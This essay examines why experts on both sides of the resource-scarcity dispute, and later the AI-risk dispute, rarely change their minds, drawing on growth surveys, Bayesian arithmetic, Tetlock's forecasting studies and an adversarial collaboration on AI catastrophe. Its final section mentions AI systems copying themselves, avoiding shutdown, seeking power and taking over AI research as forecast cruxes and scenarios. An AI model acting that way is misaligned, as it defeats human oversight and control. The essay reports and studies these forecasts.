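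The general public's answers also depend on the wording. Savin, King and colleagues (2026), in *Views of EU citizens on economic growth and implications for climate policy*, analysed answers from 16,781 people in 13 EU countries. Nearly 60% held pro-growth views, about a third were indifferent and 8% were sceptical. But they note that when other recent surveys made people choose between growth and the environment, around 60% chose the environment. Many people evidently want both and see no need to choose. All four statements in the EU survey were worded in favour of growth, which would exaggerate support if some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read.

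The 8% of EU citizens who are sceptical and the 86% of EU researchers are not directly comparable, because the two studies classified middling answers differently. King and colleagues counted researchers who gave such answers as agrowth, and therefore as sceptics, while Savin and colleagues called citizens who gave them indifferent and did not count them as sceptics.

### Which environmental problems each field names

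The surveys of growth measure researchers' conclusions, but the fields might diverge earlier, in which environmental issues they consider relevant. Suter, Bundeli and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference in *Economists and environmental researchers differ in their perceptions*. They asked 2,365 researchers who publish in economic or environmental journals to list up to nine of the most relevant environmental issues facing humanity, and sorted the answers into categories. Environmental researchers' answers covered more categories than economists' did.

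In Down To Earth's *Economists and environmental scientists see the world differently*, Suter reports that about 70% of all respondents named climate change, 51% biodiversity loss, and 43% synthetic substances such as plastics. Only 9% named fertiliser flows and 8% ocean acidification, although humanity has crossed the planetary boundaries for both. Economists were as likely as environmental researchers to mention climate change and air pollution, but less likely to mention biodiversity, changes in land use or synthetic chemicals.

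Respondents also rated the potential of seven remedies. Technological advances scored highest overall, and non-violent civil disobedience lowest. Economists rated technology and market-based measures, such as a carbon tax, higher than environmental researchers did, and rated degrowth and civil disobedience lower. Respondents who named more kinds of problem rated environmental regulation, degrowth and civil disobedience higher and technology lower, even after Suter's team controlled for research field and political orientation.

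Suter argues that people who notice only climate change can trust clean technology and market incentives, whereas those who also notice species loss and chemical pollution look for changes to the whole economy. This is plausible, because solar panels don't prevent overfishing. But the survey did not test what respondents knew. An economist who listed only climate change may know about species loss and consider it less urgent. It could also be that people who already distrust the present economy pay more attention to the damage it does. Or a general sense of alarm could lead people both to write longer lists and to prefer more drastic remedies.

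Lea-Rachel Kosnik of the University of Missouri–St. Louis and Simanti Banerjee of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln are surveying environmental and resource economists in Europe, Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Do Environmental and Natural Resource Economists Around the World Agree?* (2026) covers the first 193 responses. Some 86% agreed that protecting biodiversity is a concern, and 82% said the same of addressing climate change. More than 84% rejected the idea that unregulated markets provide the best quantity of public goods, such as clean air, and 73% considered pollution taxes or tradable permits more efficient than fixed standards. Respondents were much more divided about energy taxes and how governments should use the revenue.

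Simon therefore represents these economists poorly, since he was much less ready to call for government action. Still, the sample was only 193 people who had chosen to specialise in the environment, so their answers are weak evidence of what economists who study banks or wages believe. People can also easily agree that something "is a concern", because agreeing doesn't commit anyone to paying to address it.

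People can also be concerned about nature without holding the limits view. In Drews's survey, half the environmental and resource economists thought that growth in rich countries would never end, a larger share than in any other field except growth economics. Many economists in this field therefore seem to think that environmental damage is serious but that good policy can reduce it without ending growth.

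### Politics and values

Researchers' opinions about growth also vary with their politics. Of the 814 people in Drews's survey, 68% placed themselves left of centre and 12% right of centre. Those further to the right viewed growth more favourably. Political orientation was related to the answers on all 16 statements, even when Drews compared people in the same field. Some of the statements concern largely factual questions, such as whether an economy can have full employment without growth.

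Drews concluded that political ideology explains the differences best and most consistently, but his estimates suggest that a respondent's field can matter about as much. The odds of choosing degrowth over green growth fell by 58% with each step to the right on a seven-point political scale. The odds were therefore about 33 times as high for someone on the "left" as for someone on the "right", four steps away. Among respondents with the same politics, they were about 38 times as high for ecological economists as for environmental economists. The estimate of 38 is imprecise because very few environmental economists chose degrowth, but the difference is clearly large.

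Even combined with age, sex, country, publications and other characteristics, field and politics explained at most 26% of the variation in answers to any of the 16 statements. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, since people do not always give the same answer to the same question. But two ecologists with similar politics may easily disagree about growth.

The link with politics does not show that ideology distorts researchers' judgement. Someone may doubt the benefits of growth because she is on the left, or she may have moved left because her research convinced her that markets were destroying forests. Some answers also legitimately depend on values. People could agree on all the data and still disagree about whether governments should put equality ahead of growth.

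Drews also asked researchers why they thought their colleagues disagreed about growth and the environment. Of the 573 who gave a reason, 31% mentioned ideology, values or worldviews, about twice as many as mentioned disciplines. Others blamed a poor understanding of economics or of the environment, and some clearly meant the opposing camp's.

### Training or self-selection

Economics courses may teach students to expect substitution and invention, or students who already expect them may be more likely to choose economics. All these surveys covered people already established in their fields, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

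The history of ecological economics suggests that self-selection partly explains its members' distinctive beliefs about growth. *Ecological, Heterodox and Neoclassical Economics* (Spash and Ryan, 2010) describes how the field attracted older academics disappointed with environmental economics and younger social scientists looking for new ideas. It also identifies a group of members who trained as mainstream economists and still use mainstream methods. If people join a field partly because of what they believe about growth, a survey will find distinctive beliefs among its members even if the field taught them nothing. Clive Spash is a committed critic of mainstream economics, but his account of why people joined is consistent with the large gap between ecological and environmental economists in Drews's survey.

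Separating self-selection from the effect of teaching would require asking people the same questions before and after their training. The economists Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose did something similar for generosity in 2011, using records of whether University of Washington students donated to two campus causes. Students who went on to major in economics were less generous from the start, which suggests self-selection. Students in other subjects became less generous after taking an economics course, which suggests an effect of teaching. Both effects may also shape opinions about growth, but none of the surveys on growth followed researchers over time.

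### Whether disagreement widens with knowledge

None of these surveys tests whether the best-informed members of the two camps agree with each other more or less than the rest do. They should agree more if the camps disagree only because each is ignorant of the other's subject, and less if experts use their knowledge to defend what they already believe.

A proper test would measure knowledge with questions that have right answers, such as how real copper prices have changed since 1900 or how many mammal species have died out. It would then compare the gap in opinion between low-scoring economists and ecologists with the gap between high-scoring ones. Ideally, the questions would cover both disciplines, because an ecologist can know a lot about lakes and almost nothing about prices.

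Drews measured expertise by the number of articles a researcher had published, and found that it explained very little of the variation in researchers' views. People who had written more about growth and the environment were somewhat more likely to expect growth to end, while people who had written more about growth in general were slightly more favourable to growth on a few questions. But he reported only the average effect across all fields. If expertise made economists more confident about growth and ecologists more doubtful, the two effects could cancel out in that average. Drews thought that expertise probably works differently in different schools of thought.

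Comparing researchers with the public comes closest to a test. Drews and colleagues had put the same 16 statements to about 1,000 people in Spain in 2014. The method sorted the Spanish public into similar groups, plus a small indifferent one, but these groups' views were much closer together than those of the researchers' groups. Members of the public in the degrowth group typically still wanted rich economies to grow by about 2.5% a year, while researchers in the degrowth group wanted no growth. Researchers' opinions on different questions were also more consistent with one another than the public's were.

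This result fits the idea that knowledge drives people apart, but there are other explanations. The researchers came from many countries and had volunteered to answer a survey about their own work, whereas the public sample was entirely Spanish. Drews and colleagues suggest that researchers care more about the subject and have thought about it more often, which would make their opinions firmer and more consistent whether or not they knew more facts about it.

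## Why the evidence moved so few experts

Losing the bet in 1990 should have made a reasonable person who firmly held the limits view only slightly less confident. The two views did not imply very different metal prices over ten years, so the bet was a weak test of them.

### What one price fall is worth

Someone who gives the limits view a probability of 90% thinks the odds are 9 to 1 in its favour. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, new evidence changes the odds like this:

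new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the limits view is true / probability if the adaptation view is true)

Suppose real metal prices have a 60% chance of falling over a decade if the adaptation view is true, and a 40% chance if the limits view is true. A fall in prices then favours the adaptation view by a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An expert who was 90% confident in the limits view (odds of 9 to 1) would still be 86% confident after seeing prices fall (odds of 6 to 1).

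It would take eleven consecutive decades of falling prices, or 110 years, to move someone from 9 to 1 for the limits view to 9 to 1 against it. Even if the adaptation view is true, the chance of such a run is only 0.6¹¹, or about 0.4%. Prices would rise in some decades, and each rise would cancel one fall, so on average the reversal would take about 55 decades. In McClintick and Emmett's count of ten separate decades, Simon would have won five, so on these assumptions that record would not change anyone's odds.

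A sharper prediction works much faster. In this table, the chance of a price fall under the adaptation view is always 60%.

| Chance of a fall under the limits view | Likelihood ratio | Odds for the limits view after one fall | Falls in a row needed to reverse 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 6 to 1 | 11 |
| 20% | 3 | 3 to 1 | 4 |
| 5% | 12 | 3 to 4 | 2 |

Nobody wrote down such percentages in 1980. Ehrlich's group thought they had a good chance of winning, which suggests percentages between those in the first two rows. The size of the fall also matters, because a drop of 36% is harder to reconcile with growing scarcity than a drop of 2%.

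Ehrlich's famine forecast of 1968 was far sharper than the bet, and its failure should have ruled out the version of the limits view that it came from. But a supporter could also have expected the shortage to come later. Suppose someone in 1970 gave the limits view 90%, spread evenly over the ten decades to 2070, and the adaptation view 10%. Each decade without a worldwide shortage removes nine of the 90 points. After five such decades, the limits view has 45 points left against 10 for the adaptation view, so it is still 82% likely, and its probability drops below half only after the ninth decade.

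A person who was undecided in 1970, at 50%, would be down to 33% after the same five decades. So the evidence from that period should have changed undecided people's views a good deal and committed people's views only a little. The calculation does not establish whether anyone had good reason to start at 90%.

### Moving apart on the same evidence

The argument so far has assumed that both sides agree on how probable a price fall is under each view. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) considers people whose background beliefs differ. In one of its examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, and Bob thinks Jones is. Alice therefore becomes more confident that Smith is the stronger player, and Bob becomes more confident that Jones is, though neither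 has reasoned badly.

They proved that if the evidence depends only on the hypothesis in dispute, two people who agree on how it arises must shift their beliefs in the same direction, however far apart they start. If the evidence also depends on a second unknown, their beliefs can shift in opposite directions.

In the resource dispute, the second unknown could be whether mine owners look ahead, the point on which Norgaard attacked price records. If owners know that a shortage is coming, they hold metal back and the price rises. If they dig as fast as they can, the price falls, and their haste brings the shortage closer. Suppose an economist and an ecologist both accept these chances of a price fall over a decade:

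| | Owners look ahead | Owners dig carelessly |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage coming | 20% | 70% |
| No shortage coming | 60% | 50% |

The economist thinks a coming shortage is 20% likely and is 90% sure that owners look ahead. For her, the chance of a price fall is 25% if a shortage is coming (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70%) and 59% if it isn't. The ecologist thinks a shortage is 80% likely and is 90% sure that owners are careless, so for him the chances are 65% and 51%. When the price falls, the economist takes it as a sign of abundance, and her probability of a shortage drops from 20% to 10%. The ecologist takes it as a sign of careless depletion, and his probability rises from 80% to 84%.

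On this reading, though, a price rise would have had to make the ecologist less worried, taking him from 80% to 74%. Ehrlich bet on a rise, and it is hard to believe that he would have found a win reassuring. Under the model, the reading can be justified only if the ecologist said in 1980 that cheap metal would be a bad sign, not if he thought of it after losing.

Jern and colleagues also checked how common such cases are. When they assigned the probabilities at random, two people's beliefs moved further apart in 5% to 12% of trials, depending on how the variables were connected. Divergence is therefore uncommon but not extremely rare.

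Experiments on similar subjects have found that the same evidence can push opposing groups further apart. The psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same description of a breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became more certain that it is dangerous. Jern and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have disagreed about whether breakdowns are normal in a safe plant, though they claim only that the experiment cannot rule this explanation out. India's avoidance of famine in the late 1960s can also be read in two ways, as proof that people cope or as a narrow escape.

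In *Rational Irrationality*, the psychologists John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky fitted a model of the same type to an experiment in which they told Americans and Australians that nearly all climate scientists think humans are warming the planet. Most people became more inclined to agree, but Americans who strongly favoured free markets became less inclined to. In the model, this reversal came from a small group who actively distrusted climate scientists. People who expect scientists to collude have reason to be suspicious when nearly all of them agree.

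American air and water became much cleaner after 1970, which was more evidence that both camps could claim. Simon cited the improvement to support his optimism. Sabin objects that it came partly from laws that environmentalists such as Ehrlich had fought for, including those that removed lead from petrol. An article in *The Atlantic*, excerpted in Hot Air's *The peculiar blindness of experts* (2019), makes the same criticism. Comparing equally rich countries with stricter and looser laws would help separate the effect of wealth from the effect of regulation, but neither Simon's argument nor Ehrlich's relied on such comparisons.

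In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst sees a limit to all these models. Under the standard theory, a person's present opinion must equal her best estimate of her future opinion, so she can expect to change her mind but not in a particular direction. Yet people often can predict the direction. A student choosing between ecology and economics may have a fair idea which course would leave her more worried about the planet. Dorst thinks such predictable changes can still be rational when evidence is ambiguous, but only if philosophers give up part of the standard theory. If he is wrong, any predictable effect of training on opinion is a bias.

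### Tetlock's twenty-year study

The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how far experts fall short of Bayes' theorem. In the 1980s he had watched American advisers on the left and right explain away their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union, according to the summary of his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007). He recruited about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, promised them anonymity, and collected roughly 28,000 predictions. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

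A typical question offered three possible outcomes, and the expert gave each a probability. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins gives the example of whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. Well-calibrated experts are right about 70% of the time when they say 70%. Experts who discriminate well give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

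The average expert in Tetlock's study did only slightly better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability, and slightly worse than a rule of predicting that recent trends would continue. Caplan has objected that Tetlock asked hard questions and left out the easy ones that experts would have answered well. That is a fair defence of their narrow lead over equal probabilities, but not of their doing worse than the trend rule, which was tested on the same questions.

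Tetlock's experts included people on both sides of the resource dispute. In a passage quoted in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, he describes "environmental doomsters", who thought the world was running out of everything, and "cornucopian boomsters", who thought people could find substitutes for everything. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, an expert's place on this scale was only weakly related to accuracy, and moderates forecast better than people at either end.

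Experts' style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" combine many smaller ones and often doubt themselves. The best foxes' forecasts accounted for about 20% of the variation in outcomes, the worst hedgehogs' for less than 7%, and those of statistical models for 47%. Hedgehogs did worse in their own specialities than outside them, perhaps because they knew more facts they could fit to their big idea.

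Tetlock also asked experts in advance how probable an outcome would be if their own view was right and if a rival view was right. From their answers, he could calculate how much the outcome should change their confidence in their own view. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, when events went against them, foxes made 59% of the required change and hedgehogs made 19%. When events went their way, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%.

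This lopsidedness matters a great deal when the evidence is mixed. Take the ten decades of metal prices again, with five wins for each side and a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A perfect Bayesian who starts at 9 to 1 ends at 9 to 1. If a hedgehog takes 80% of each favourable step and 19% of each unfavourable one, the odds rise to about 31 to 1:

9 × 1.5^(5 × 0.80 − 5 × 0.19) ≈ 31

A hedgehog on the other side would become equally sure of the opposite conclusion. Tetlock's percentages are averages from political forecasts, so the figure of 31 is only an illustration, but it shows how a record that favours neither side can make both more confident.

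Collins reports that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes' forecasts, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors partly cancelled out. Outsiders may therefore do better to average Ehrlich's and Simon's confident forecasts than to try to pick the right one.

Most of Tetlock's questions covered only a few years, and ecologists were not among the main groups he recruited. He and three colleagues later scored some much longer forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997. In *Long range subjective probability*, they report that specialists were better than other experts at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons over periods of up to 25 years, but no better at predicting changes in national borders. Expertise evidently helps long-range forecasts more on some subjects than on others. Nobody has run a similar test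 of forecasts about resources and ecosystems.

### Excuses on both sides

When their predictions failed, Tetlock's experts rarely concluded that they had misunderstood the world. LeCompte lists seven defences they used: the test was unfair, an outside shock interfered, the forecast was almost right, only the timing was wrong, the future is unpredictable, they had erred on the safe side, or they had bad luck. Participants in the resource dispute used several of these.

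| Defence | Limits view | Adaptation view |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong only on timing | Ehrlich still expected metal prices to rise "eventually" | Simon expected countries to clean up once they were richer |
| Outside interference | The Ehrlichs pointed to cheap oil and a recession | Simon blamed governments for much environmental damage |
| The wrong test | Ehrlich thought metals mattered less than ecosystems | Simon thought physical conditions mattered less than human welfare |
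| Luck | Some scientists credited Simon with lucky timing | The climatologist Ellsaesser said Hansen "lucked out" |

Ehrlich is the clearer case because he had accepted the metals as a test and changed his account of them after losing. However, the Ehrlichs wrote in 1996 that the group had voiced doubts beforehand. Simon gave his reasons in 1995 and 1996, before anyone knew how the 15 trends would turn out. Those reasons may have been excuses prepared in advance or what his theory had implied all along.

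The Ehrlichs used the "almost right" defence when they chose other dates for comparing copper prices. Later writers defended them by saying their error was "on the safe side", since it is better to exaggerate a warning than to give it too late. Sabin doubts that excessive alarm is safe. He blames forecasts of expensive fossil fuels and scarce silicon for over-ambitious business plans at American solar companies, some of which went bankrupt. He is equally critical of Simon, whose optimism gave people a reason to delay the laws that made the air cleaner.

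Some of these defences may be true. A forecaster can be right about a trend and wrong about the date, and the calculation with ten decades shows that an honest supporter of the limits view could say so and stay fairly confident. Tetlock's best evidence of bias is that experts often said their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but almost never excused a rival on the same grounds. When he gave experts credit for near misses and for errors on the safe side, the foxes still scored better unless the credit was implausibly large.

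Gardner and Tetlock (2011) proposed in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that rival advocates say in advance what they each expect to happen and what would lead them to say "I was wrong". Ehrlich and Simon had agreed on a payment, but not on what either would have to concede.

### Weighing the explanations

Experts were slow to change their minds largely because the debate combined several separate questions. An ecologist worried mainly about the climate can accept everything economists have found about copper and stay just as worried, and an economist can accept that the Newfoundland cod collapsed and still expect metals to stay cheap. This explains why decades of price data had so little effect on ecologists, but it doesn't excuse anyone who treated those data as decisive until they went against their view.

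Experts' disciplines and politics affect how they interpret the evidence mostly by shaping their background beliefs. Economists learn to assume that resource owners plan for the future, while ecologists study animals that don't. Researchers' politics are also related to their views on growth, and political conflict makes it harder to admit a mistake. Sabin describes how American conservatives cited Ehrlich's failed forecasts as a reason to doubt climate science. The judge Richard Posner complained that Ehrlich had helped people who dismiss environmentalism altogether "by repeatedly crying wolf". An ecologist who admitted that the famine forecasts were wrong could therefore expect opponents to quote the admission against warnings about the climate.

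Reputation probably does more to explain why Ehrlich and Simon kept their views than why their colleagues did. Tetlock and Gardner write, in passages that Life Itself reproduces, that psychologists have long known that people cling harder to a belief once they have committed to it in public. Sabin thinks the ready audience for both men encouraged them to make more dramatic claims. In Tetlock's study, the better-known experts were somewhat less accurate. But the experts in his study made excuses even though they were anonymous, so fear of public embarrassment cannot be the whole explanation, and people also want to look competent to themselves.

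Lack of contact explains less than it first seems to. Ehrlich and Simon read each other's work for years, and according to Sabin, their quarrel made both men's arguments worse. Tetlock tried a gentler approach, asking experts to work through detailed scenarios in which events took a different course. Hedgehogs mostly dismissed the scenarios they disliked, while foxes took them too seriously. Collins reports that in one exercise, on whether Quebec would leave Canada, the foxes' probabilities for the alternatives added up to more than 200%. The ecologists and economists who met near Stockholm in 1994 did better, perhaps partly because they had chosen to come. They also had to agree on the wording of a joint paper, which gave them a reason to find out exactly where they differed.

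### People who changed their minds

Some people did change their minds, in both directions. Simon had once been a Malthusian. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish statistician and former Greenpeace supporter, read an interview with Simon in 1997 and set out with a group of his students to prove him wrong. They checked Simon's claims against official statistics, and Lomborg concluded that most of them held up. His book *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001) made him famous, but scientists including Holdren and Schneider criticized it fiercely and accused him of using the evidence selectively.

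Stewart Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, had studied biology under Ehrlich at Stanford. By 2009 he had concluded that the population problem was easing, because people who move to cities have fewer children. He had also come to support nuclear power after opposing it, because he now worried more about climate change than about reactors. Brand moved towards the adaptation view on population and towards the limits view on the climate, which makes sense only if these are separate questions.

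Herman Daly began as an economist who saw growth as the cure for poverty. He turned against growth in the late 1960s, after studying under Georgescu-Roegen and teaching in the poor north-east of Brazil. A theoretical argument and direct experience seem to have influenced him more than any statistical record.

Rising commodity prices persuaded the British investor Jeremy Grantham, who wrote in 2011 that the days of cheap resources were over. His index of 33 commodities had fallen by about 70% over the century to 2002, then regained the whole loss in a few years. He thought such a large break from the old trend was very unlikely to be chance. But according to Jacks, commodity prices had just reached the top of a long cycle, and they soon fell again. Grantham responded to evidence, as textbooks recommend, but a few years of high prices were weaker evidence than he thought.

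Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, who trained as an environmental scientist, moved closer to Simon's view because of the much longer record of metal prices. She limited her conclusion to minerals and remains concerned about the climate.

Many economists have also become more worried about climate change as the evidence accumulated, according to the survey of 738 of them. This may be the largest shift of opinion in the dispute, and it happened without a famous bet. Economists could accept the physical evidence without giving up their theory, which already treated pollution as a market failure.

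These cases are a poor sample because people who change sides and write a book about it get more attention than people who quietly lower a probability from 80% to 60%. Still, most of these people changed their minds about one part of the dispute, and several had checked the figures themselves before they had a public position to defend. Lomborg and Simon both became committed advocates afterwards, and neither is known for changing sides again.

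## Bets, forecasting studies and joint inquiries on AI risk

Opinion about AI is easier to follow than opinion about resources because forecasters are collecting it as probabilities early in the dispute. The most useful figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group co-founded by Philip Tetlock. Its panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the founding report, describes monthly surveys of these groups and the general public.

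The panel's experts give a catastrophe caused by AI a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts these figures with a 25% chance of human extinction, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei gave that 25% to things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. The panel's experts and superforecasters do think a major harmful event driven by AI is more likely than not by 2050, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Since the experts give a catastrophe only a 2% chance by then, they must have a much smaller event in mind.

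International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reports that respondents in another survey gave a 20% chance that AI would do something "catastrophic" within five years, harming humanity or causing a million deaths. That is more than 60 times the panel's figure for 2030. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since many events could count as harming humanity. The article's headline also refers to one in five scientists, which is a different claim from a 20% chance.

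*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) suggests that people make up their estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. One of its examples is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks the chance that AI kills everyone is above 10%. Harford has a point, because nobody can check whether 10% was a better estimate than 2%. But the numbers still show how much two people disagree and whether either has changed their view.

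*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half the AI researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. Someone who gives catastrophe only a 2% chance could reasonably want to slow down, so this result does not show that the researchers expect one.

The panel's views on speed have changed only a little. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Most of these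 experts also expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100 and, if it does, put the most likely midpoint at 2050. AGI here means a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all the desk work in every occupation, for at most five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panel members would agree that AGI exists, so the answers are forecasts of the panel's agreement rather than of AGI's arrival. The Institute had already corrected an earlier report that blurred this distinction, as recorded in a reader's comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

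### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Institute ran a study similar to one Gardner and Tetlock had proposed in 2011. It brought together people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find observations that would change their minds. The results appeared in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", and later in a journal as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

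Each group had 11 members. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts on the subject. The members of the concerned group were all experts, whom the Institute found through the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk. The two groups therefore differed in expertise and social circle as well as in opinion. The concerned group's forecast also does not represent AI experts in general.

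Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these median forecasts:

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
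| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main influence on events | 2045 | 2450 |

An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse in which, for a million years, humanity either stayed below a million people or produced less than $1 trillion a year. Powerful AI meant AI that surpasses human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

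The groups barely converged, and many participants said that any change in their views did not come from the study's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason they still disagreed. However, one reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's list, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

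This omission matters because the sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps. If an argument for catastrophe has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely, the conclusion is only 35% likely. The concerned group could apply the same arithmetic to survival, which would also be only 35% likely if humanity had to get ten things right with a 90% chance at each. The two groups would have to agree on whether catastrophe or survival needs the long chain of events before the multiplication could support either side.

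Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, the medians imply that the concerned group gave it roughly a 23% chance once such AI exists (20/88), and the sceptics about 0.13% (0.12/90). Almost all of the gap between their forecasts therefore comes from different expectations of what powerful AI would do.

The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard, while the concerned group cited the precedent of humans, whose arrival had wiped out large mammals on most continents. When the Institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a probability of 30%, close to the concerned group's 40%. Many sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

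### How the study scored a crux

The Institute looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's forecasts for 2100. To score a question, it needed three probabilities from each person: the chance that the answer would be yes, the chance of catastrophe if it was yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was no.

The "value of information" score measures how much the answer to a question should change one person's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the study's data and code page, gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%. She thinks a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030 is 15% likely, but her forecast of catastrophe would still be 3% if it happened. The question about the attack therefore has no value of information for her, however important the attack would be.

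A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures how far the answer should bring two people together. Suppose a concerned and a sceptical person consider whether evaluators will find dangerous abilities in an AI system by 2030. These numbers are invented:

| | Concerned | Sceptical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 26% | 0.40% | 25.6 points |
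| If they do not | 16% | 0.05% | 16.0 points |

The concerned person thinks a discovery is 40% likely, and the sceptic thinks it is 20% likely. A discovery would widen the gap to 25.6 percentage points, and no discovery would narrow it to 16.0. An outsider who takes the average probability, 30%, expects a gap of about 18.9 points (0.3 × 25.6 + 0.7 × 16.0). Answering the question would therefore close about 5% of the gap on average.

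The expected gap shrinks only because the two people disagree about how likely the discovery is. If both had said 30%, each would expect their own forecast to stay the same on average, and the expected gap would not change either. A good crux must therefore be something the two sides predict differently now and whose outcome would change their view of the long run.

The study found few such questions. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to narrow the median pair's gap of 22.7 points by about 1.2, or roughly 5%. Finding such abilities would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while years of progress without such a finding would reassure the concerned group.

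Most of the other strong questions mattered to only one side, so evidence that persuaded one group would often not persuade the other. The concerned group cared about progress in alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. The sceptics cared about lethal technologies and about AI systems harmfully seeking power.

### Which cruxes have come closer

The question about dangerous abilities runs until 2030, and its answer may depend on how its terms are interpreted. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the AI would only have to start new copies of itself when somebody shut one down, or would have to break into secure private computing clusters and run there. The second is much harder. AI systems may meet the easier standard long before the harder one, and the two groups could then disagree about whether the question had resolved.

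Another informative question was whether the participants' peers would become more or less worried. Several well-known researchers became more worried in 2026, but most of them belong to the concerned camp, so this is less informative than a similar shift among sceptics would be.

The clearest results so far concern what AI systems can do. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts somewhat less, and only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end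 of 2027.

An earlier tournament supports the same conclusion. According to You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent*, superforecasters in 2022 assigned an average probability of 9.7% to AI results that later occurred, while AI experts assigned 24.6%.

These errors count against the sceptics' judgement of how fast AI progresses, since nearly all the sceptics in the joint study were superforecasters. They are weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is, because participants on both sides had already said that progress in many abilities, and AI's near-term effect on the economy, would hardly change their minds about catastrophe. And most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment.

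### Where "AI 2027" and its critics agree

Two widely read publications from April 2025 state the opposing sides of the dispute over speed most clearly. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. "AI as Normal Technology", by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did.

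*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, disputes six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Three are about how capable AI can become and how fast: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to progress, and that superintelligence is a meaningless or impossible idea. The others are about danger and how to respond to it. According to the group, Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without aligning it, and can give low priority to risks that are speculative or not immediate. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a middle ground was hard to find because people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

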